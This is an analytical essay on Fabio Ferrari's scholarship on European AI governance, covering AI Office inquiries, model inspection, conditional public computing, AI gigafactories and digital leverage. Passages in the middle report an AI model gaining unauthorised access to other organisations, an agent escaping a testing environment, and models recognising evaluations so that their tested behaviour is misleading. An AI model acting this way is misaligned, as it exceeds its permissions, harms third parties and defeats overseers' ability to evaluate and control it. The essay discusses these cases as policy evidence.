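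The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their Article 55 duties. According to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright.

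Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which retells a Euronews report, adds that an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three other organisations. The AI Office questioned both companies because it judged the documents they had voluntarily disclosed insufficient. This is better evidence for Ferrari's argument than another complaint about model cards, because even companies that had signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models did not share enough for the regulator.

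By early December, the Commission was assessing the companies' replies. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal investigations could open that month. So the office has started to inspect, but it has not yet shown that it can make a developer change a model.

### Misuse and models that recognise a test

Ferrari's framework can seem to favour openness at the expense of security, because modifiability may be as valuable to criminals as it is to regulators. Anyone who can download a model's weights can try to remove its safeguards by fine-tuning it, and the developer cannot recall the copies.

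The objection is sound against one version of the condition. Ferrari uses "modifiability" for both a regulator's power to make a developer change a model and users' freedom to change it themselves. Only users' freedom requires open weights. A regulator can order changes to a completely closed model, so a government could fully accept the regulatory version and still oppose the release of dangerous weights. But independent researchers and small companies would then depend more on the developer, and Ferrari wants to reduce that dependence.

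Inspection has a different weakness. Recent models sometimes show signs of detecting that they are being tested, and when they do, good behaviour in the test is poor evidence of how they will behave in ordinary use. This matters for the AI Act, which relies heavily on evaluations.

The five layers help here because most of them concern how the developer made the model. An inspector with the training scripts and fine-tuning data can see what the developer rewarded, regardless of how the model behaves during the inspection. This would not be enough to predict confidently how the model will behave, because the weights are billions of numbers that nobody can read directly, and a developer can reward the right behaviour and still get a model that misbehaves. But an inspector who has these materials as well as test results is much harder to mislead than one who has only test results.

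### Negotiable objects and existential risk

The three authors want readers to see AI systems as "negotiable objects" rather than "mysterious forces that pose existential risks for humanity". In his chapter, Ferrari says that oversight should not rest on "speculative ideas about human extinction", because companies use talk of superintelligence to influence lawmakers and because, he thinks, treating AI as an existential risk leaves no room for democratic negotiation.

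Ferrari has a point about lobbying, since OpenAI publicly supported regulation while pressing the EU to weaken the AI Act. But a company's motive for repeating a warning about AI's dangers doesn't affect whether the warning is true, and some people who give it have nothing to sell. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make neural networks practical, left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers.

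The argument about democracy is weaker because it ties "mysterious" too closely to "existential". A system can be material, open to inspection and extremely dangerous. Governments have negotiated over nuclear weapons for decades because the weapons could kill so many people.

European law has moved away from Ferrari's position on this point. The European Commission lists loss of control among the systemic risks that developers must address, along with chemical, biological and nuclear risks. After the break-in at Hugging Face, it is difficult to dismiss as speculation the risk of an AI system acting outside its developer's control, although the break-in did not threaten humanity.

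Surprisingly, Ferrari's framework also suits the people he criticises. Someone who fears losing control of AI would want to know who has enough computing power to train a dangerous model, what the model can do, and whether anyone can change or stop it. The "kill switch" that US lawmakers have proposed requiring for models that pose severe risks is a crude form of modifiability.

The framework would need to reach further to serve that purpose, because a dangerous model could do harm before its developer sells it. Bot Mutiny reports that the OpenAI agent escaped from a testing environment and that legal experts disagree about whether the Act applies to the incidents. One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties apply to models on the market. Measurement is also a problem because, as *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* points out, no inspector can verify an AI system's capabilities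 as reliably as nuclear inspectors can measure physical material.

### From rules to institutions

The 2023 article focuses more on what must be open to scrutiny than on who will scrutinise it. Kuai and Ferrari give more weight to the second question in "From Regulatory Design to Institutional Reordering", their introduction to the 2026 special issue. In *New Special Issue on Generative AI Governance in iCS*, they describe governance as "not merely a question of regulation" but also of institutional power, labour struggle and public accountability. The study of the Hollywood writers fits this wider view because a union can govern AI at work without inspecting a model.

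In the same issue, Napoli and Adi (2025) argue for building new institutions. In their view, governments failed with social media partly because they put innovation first, trusted companies to regulate themselves and had no dedicated regulator. The EU has at least avoided the last mistake by creating the AI Office.

Natali Helberger, a law scholar whom Ferrari interviewed for the 2025 book, closes the issue with *The GenAI governance gap* (2026). Europe certainly has a gap between its legal powers and the staff available to use them. In July 2026 the AI Office had 145 staff, according to Soares, including 34 on the regulation and compliance team and 38 on the AI safety team. Chloé Touzet of the campaign group SaferAI wants them to concentrate on the few companies with the most capable models. National regulators are further behind. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight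 of the 27 member states had given the Commission a contact for market surveillance, 高 reports.

Enforcement also provokes political opposition. When the Commission announced an €890 million fine for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies. The Commission has asked for 38 more people for the AI Office, and whether it gets them depends on the EU's 2027 budget.

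## What states can do besides regulating: public computing and conditions on public money

Regulation is only one way a state can influence AI. Governments also subsidise AI companies, buy their products and own some of the supercomputers on which researchers train models. In *State roles in platform governance* (2023), Ferrari argues that these activities affect how freely a state can regulate. He distinguishes four roles. A state is a regulator when it sets limits on companies, a facilitator when it tries to attract investment and help markets grow, a buyer when it purchases technology, and a producer when it owns and provides technology itself.

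Ferrari showed in his 2026 lecture that the EU plays all four roles at once. It restricts AI developers through the AI Act while trying to attract AI investment, as former Italian prime minister Mario Draghi urged in a 2024 report on European competitiveness. It also buys Nvidia GPUs for publicly owned supercomputers, because Europe has no comparable chip of its own.

Ferrari sees two dilemmas for the EU. Its wish to facilitate digital markets limits what it can do as a regulator. Because it produces so little AI infrastructure, as a buyer it depends more heavily on the big technology companies, especially for cloud computing. He calls such conflicts "defining features" of relations between states and platforms, which implies that governments can manage but not eliminate them.

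Ferrari had worked out both conflicts in his thesis, using a set of roles from the geographer Rory Horner. He argued that as long as Amazon, Google and Microsoft own most of the computing, some European money for AI ends up with them, so the EU subsidises companies whose market power it is trying to restrain. He could not say how much they received. In 2019, public and private investment in AI in the EU came to between €7.9 billion and €9 billion, and about half went on pay for employees and academics. Some of the rest surely reached the cloud companies, but the subsidy may have been smaller than his argument suggests, at least before generative AI made computing a much larger expense.

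Ferrari's main example of the EU's weakness as a producer is GAIA-X, which the French and German economics ministries presented in 2019. Supporters hoped it would reduce Europe's dependence on American and Chinese cloud providers. Its mission statement then ruled out building physical infrastructure, and GAIA-X became a software system for connecting existing providers. Amazon and Microsoft openly challenged the plan and later joined it. In explaining what happened, Ferrari concentrates on lobbying by such companies. He mentions bureaucracy and infighting as other possible explanations but doesn't weigh them, so we can't tell from this case whether a better-run project would have succeeded.

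### AI infrastructure as a public utility

Ferrari's first remedy was for Europe to produce AI infrastructure itself. In the January 2024 chapter where he dismissed warnings about AI misinformation as overblown, he also called for "producing AI infrastructure as a public utility". A public utility is an institution that provides an essential service, such as water or electricity. He gave three reasons for this proposal.

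Ferrari concludes that European companies cannot compete on equal terms with the companies that started building worldwide networks of data centres early. Such a network costs a huge amount to build, and the early companies have had years to improve theirs. They also attract more users, whose data helps them improve further.

Another argument concerns downstream effects, the influence of infrastructure on everything people build with it. Ferrari borrows it from the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman, who thinks utility rules could prevent harm at the source by changing a company's business model. For instance, a public provider of computing could require its customers to respect human rights and fair labour standards.

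For his last reason, Ferrari draws on the economist Mariana Mazzucato. He repeats his complaint that companies profit from publicly funded research and argues that public infrastructure would steer innovation towards what citizens need.

The high costs that keep European companies out of the market would also face a European government that built a computing utility. MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona, cost €202 million, according to Ferrari's conference paper *The infrastructural state* (2024), which developed the utility idea. The planned AI gigafactories, a larger class of computing centre, would each cost at least 20 times as much. Power lines last for decades, but AI hardware "ages like milk", as the policy researchers Saari and Wu (2026) put it in their slide presentation *Political Economy of the Private AI*. The government would therefore have to keep rebuilding the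 utility.

The downstream argument also fits the utility model less well than Ferrari suggests. A water company normally has to supply everyone who pays and doesn't ask what they do with the water, whereas Ferrari wants a provider that asks what its users do with the service. That may be a good idea, but it makes the service less like a utility and more like a research grant, which is close to the position he eventually reached.

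### Conditional computing

By December 2024, Ferrari, Van Dijck and Van den Bosch had concluded that Europe could not win a spending race. They argued this in a chapter of *Time to Build a European Digital Ecosystem*, a collection by Bria, Ryan and colleagues (2024). The EU had set aside €2.1 billion for AI factories, mostly to upgrade nine existing supercomputers for AI. They thought this was so far below American companies' spending that a larger budget would not close the gap, and that much of the extra money would go to Nvidia anyway.

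They proposed "conditional computing", in which public investments in AI come with clear conditions on how people develop and use the technology. They call the opposite, treating AI as an end in itself, "relentless computing". Conditions would apply both when a public body buys equipment and when somebody uses it.

The model case for hardware is LUMI, a supercomputer in Finland that runs on hydropower and uses GPUs from AMD, an American rival of Nvidia. AMD's programming software, ROCm, is open source, so anyone can use and change it. Nvidia's equivalent, CUDA, is closed, and many developers use it, so they would have to adapt their code to switch to other chips. The authors want the EU to set similar criteria for any company that supplies an AI factory.

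For software, they would tie public money to openness and transparency. They would also fund research into alternatives to the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, though they admit that such alternatives may not scale as well as the leading models. One example is xLSTM, which the Austrian start-up NXAI is developing from an older type of network.

Talent is the hardest of the three to buy. According to the paper, young researchers join big technology companies for the pay, the equipment and the chance to learn from senior colleagues, so public institutions need to offer a similar community. Start-ups that receive public computing should accept conditions in return, such as rules on privacy, discrimination and energy use, or a requirement to offer affordable access to what they build. Draghi had suggested a more commercial bargain, in which small companies would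 receive computing in exchange for equity options or royalties.

Mistral, the French developer that many politicians saw as Europe's answer to OpenAI, is a cautionary example. It ran early experiments on Leonardo, a public EU supercomputer in Italy, but this help did not keep it from later paying CoreWeave, an American cloud company, for the Nvidia GPUs on which it trained its model.

The authors consider the EU's AI-BOOST competition a better arrangement. A committee chose four start-ups to share €1 million and eight million GPU hours on public machines. Eight million GPU hours is about 900 GPUs running continuously for a year, which is useful for a specialised translation model but far too little for a frontier model.

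LUMI is only a partial success. Hydropower is plentiful in the Nordic countries, so the energy condition would cost more to meet elsewhere. Europe's money also went to AMD, an American chip company. Buying from AMD weakens Nvidia's hold on the market but does little for European independence, which the authors also want.

### AI factories and gigafactories

In his 2026 lecture, Ferrari counted about 25,000 GPUs in the European network of 15 AI factories. That is about 2% of the more than 1.3 million GPUs that Meta alone had. The comparison is rough because a new GPU does far more work than an old one.

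Europe does better by the standards of scientific computing. The EU and participating states buy and run public supercomputers through EuroHPC. One of these machines, JUPITER in Germany, ranks among the ten most powerful in the world, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026). But the ranking omits many private AI clusters because their owners never enter them.

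The lecture also lists five gigafactories with 100,000 GPUs, but doesn't make clear whether that is the total or the number at each site. When the call opened on 30 July, Stan (2026) reported in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that each site would have at least 100,000 advanced AI chips. By then, the plan had grown to as many as seven gigafactories, and the number of AI factories had grown to 19. Seven gigafactories would hold at least 700,000 chips, more than half the number the lecture gives for Meta. But they are not due to operate until mid-2028, according to Euronews' *EU opens call for seven 'gigafactories' to train AI technologies* (2026), and Meta will presumably keep buying chips in the meantime.

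Stan writes that the plan needs roughly €30 billion, with about €10 billion coming from the EU and its member states and the rest from private investors, but that only about €1 billion had been committed when the call opened. Some of the public money would buy computing time. Portugal, for example, has offered up to €200 million for time at a site in Sines, and EuroHPC would match that amount, according to The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026).

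In September 2025, Commission president Ursula von der Leyen described the private sector's response to the gigafactories as "overwhelming". Thirteen months later, Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported that nobody had submitted a bid and that the Commission had moved the deadline from 12 November to 3 December. The extension suggests that potential bidders were not ready, but having no bids three weeks before a deadline does not prove failure, because companies often file large bids at the last moment.

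### Public, mixed and private ownership

The lecture's question about who owns the means of producing language models has three possible answers, and Ferrari finds a problem with each:

| Ownership | Public control over purchases | Public control over access and use | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Greatest, including the choice of chips | Greatest, including who gets computing time | Risks of a planned economy |
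| Public-private | Limited by the consortium | Limited by investors' terms, such as licences and expected profits | Conflict between public and private values |
| Private | None | None, with no long-term say and unclear returns for society | Shareholders' interests come first |

Ferrari presumably uses "risks of a planned economy" to mean that officials would have to decide who deserves scarce computing, and might choose badly or favour well-connected companies. The AI-BOOST committee made decisions of this kind. In 2024 he and his co-authors had denied that rationing computing amounted to central planning, so he deserves credit for naming the danger in the lecture.

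Central planning would become a serious danger only if the state were the only provider of computing power. A start-up denied time on a public supercomputer can still rent GPUs from a company. Research councils also ration grants by committee, and few people call that a planned economy, because scientists can look for money elsewhere. Ferrari had already warned in his thesis that state ownership is no "magic bullet", since it can also turn into exclusive control.

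Public ownership is weaker than the table suggests. A public owner can choose any chip on the market, but there is no European GPU.

Gigafactories belong in the middle row, fairly close to the bottom one. The tender calls for a "predominantly industrial, market-driven model", as Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) points out, and treats public money partly as guaranteed demand. A state that only buys computing time can set conditions for the hours it pays for, but it would have much less say over the rest of the facility. So Europe's largest public investment in AI computing may give the public less control than LUMI does.

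### Bargaining with Nvidia and with start-ups

Ferrari and his co-authors say Europe is much too small to compete on spending, but also that it is a "major buyer" whose market power can influence industry standards. These claims are hard to reconcile. A network with 25,000 GPUs can't dictate terms to Nvidia, which has customers that own more than a million.

An order for 700,000 chips would give Europe more bargaining power, but only if it were placed by a single buyer. Separate consortia will probably negotiate for each gigafactory, mostly with private money, and their investors will want the chips that customers already know how to program. Saari and Wu suggest pooling supply and demand and buying from more than one vendor. They also describe how Nvidia invests in, supplies and buys from many of the smaller cloud companies. A consortium that relies on such a company would have another reason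 not to offend Nvidia.

A small buyer can still choose a supplier other than Nvidia, as LUMI's owners did. It can also set conditions that don't need a supplier's consent, such as where the electricity comes from. These powers are worthwhile, but they aren't enough to change how Nvidia behaves.

Start-ups, by contrast, may refuse the conditions and go elsewhere. Mistral is weak evidence for this because it left Leonardo when there were few conditions to escape, and it seems to have wanted better or more readily available machines. But adding conditions to the public offer would have given it another reason to leave.

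The authors' comparison with the AstraZeneca vaccine helps explain why it is hard to attach conditions to public computing. They point out that the British government's investment came with a not-for-profit model during the pandemic. But AstraZeneca could get the vaccine only from Oxford University, which had developed it, whereas a start-up can buy GPU hours from dozens of companies. Public computing therefore has to be cheap enough to make up for its conditions, and every extra condition raises the subsidy needed.

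EuroHPC already gives research projects free access on the condition that they publish, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation. This is a small burden for academics, who would usually publish anyway, but it would be a much larger one for a company that plans to sell access to a closed model.

A rule about how a company uses a public computer stops applying once the company moves to other machines. An equity stake or royalty would continue after the move. If the EU had taken a small share in Mistral, it would have gained from the company's growth even when Mistral used CoreWeave's chips. Draghi's bargain, presented as one example among several, may be the most practical condition in the chapter, but it would return money to the public without securing openness or control.

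### Who runs the model afterwards

Saari and Wu have a more basic objection to Europe's plans. Public computing programmes mostly provide machines for training, which for a large model means one very long run. They expect most future demand and profit to come from inference, the computing a model needs each time somebody uses it. Europe could pay for the training and then hand the finished model to a private cloud market that American companies dominate. Saari, who wrote another chapter of the 2024 collection, does not oppose public investment.

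Ferrari and his co-authors understood that training and inference both need computing, but their examples are about training. Conditions on use could answer part of the objection. A government could require a start-up to release its model's weights, so that a European company or a hospital could run the model without asking permission. It could also forbid an exclusive deal with one cloud provider or require a low price for schools.

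Conditions on a start-up cannot create European data centres that are good at inference, or enough demand to keep them busy. Open weights might make the problem worse, because Amazon could download the model and run it more cheaply than any European rival. According to Saari and Wu, European providers mostly seek customers in defence, the public sector and regulated industries, where demand is limited and scattered.

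Governments could help by becoming regular buyers of inference. If a gigafactory's public computing hours went to running models for hospitals and tax offices, the state would support European providers and could set conditions on a service it uses every day. This would require a change in practice, since the Ada Lovelace Institute's comparison of existing public computing schemes found that most primarily serve researchers.

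Switzerland has tried something close to what Ferrari recommends. In September 2025, two public universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, a language model trained on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They made its weights, training data and code openly available. Public involvement extended to distribution, as Swisscom, a telecoms company majority-owned by the Swiss state, agreed to offer the model to customers.

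Apertus shows that public money can produce a language model that meets strict conditions on openness. It is a poor test of whether companies would accept those conditions, because it was built by universities, which had no secret product to protect. It also ran on Nvidia chips and was well behind the best commercial models on release. It may be good enough for someone who wants a model they can inspect, but probably not for a company that wants the most capable assistant for its programmers.

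### The Veni project and digital leverage

In the lecture, Ferrari complained that nobody has a framework for checking whether public investments in AI benefit society. He compared this with research funding, where scientists who won't make their data findable and reusable can lose their grants. His current project is meant to supply such a framework for computing. According to Utrecht University's *33 Utrecht researchers receive Veni grant*, it will combine a pilot study in one country with an analysis of AI facilities across the EU. Its Veni grant is worth up to €320,000 over three years.

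Ferrari wants to know why governments build AI infrastructure, who gets to use it, who makes these decisions, and what lets public value and competitiveness coexist. In the project summary, Ferrari promises "win-win scenarios", which is a hopeful assumption to build into a study. The most useful finding might be a list of conditions that cost too much, or a case in which a government had to choose between a greener computer and a faster one.

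Ferrari's newest idea, digital leverage, concerns the power gained by holding a position in AI production that others must pass through or negotiate with. The Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre where he was a guest researcher in June 2026, describes it as an alternative to "digital sovereignty". People who talk about sovereignty usually ask how to reduce an existing dependence, while Ferrari asks how somebody built it. So far, little more than this definition is public.

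It does improve on conditional computing in one respect, by putting bargaining power first. How much a state can demand depends on how much the other side needs what it offers, and GPU hours are easy to find elsewhere. The lecture had already presented chips as a tool of foreign policy. European developers who build on American technology can work quickly but are exposed to decisions in Washington, while those who build on European technology need subsidies and have to learn new ways of working.

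The whole AI industry depends on one European company, ASML in the Netherlands, which is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, including Nvidia's. In principle, this gives the Netherlands far more leverage than AI factories could. But the Dutch government restricted ASML's exports to China after pressure from the United States, so it doesn't always decide alone how to use that leverage.
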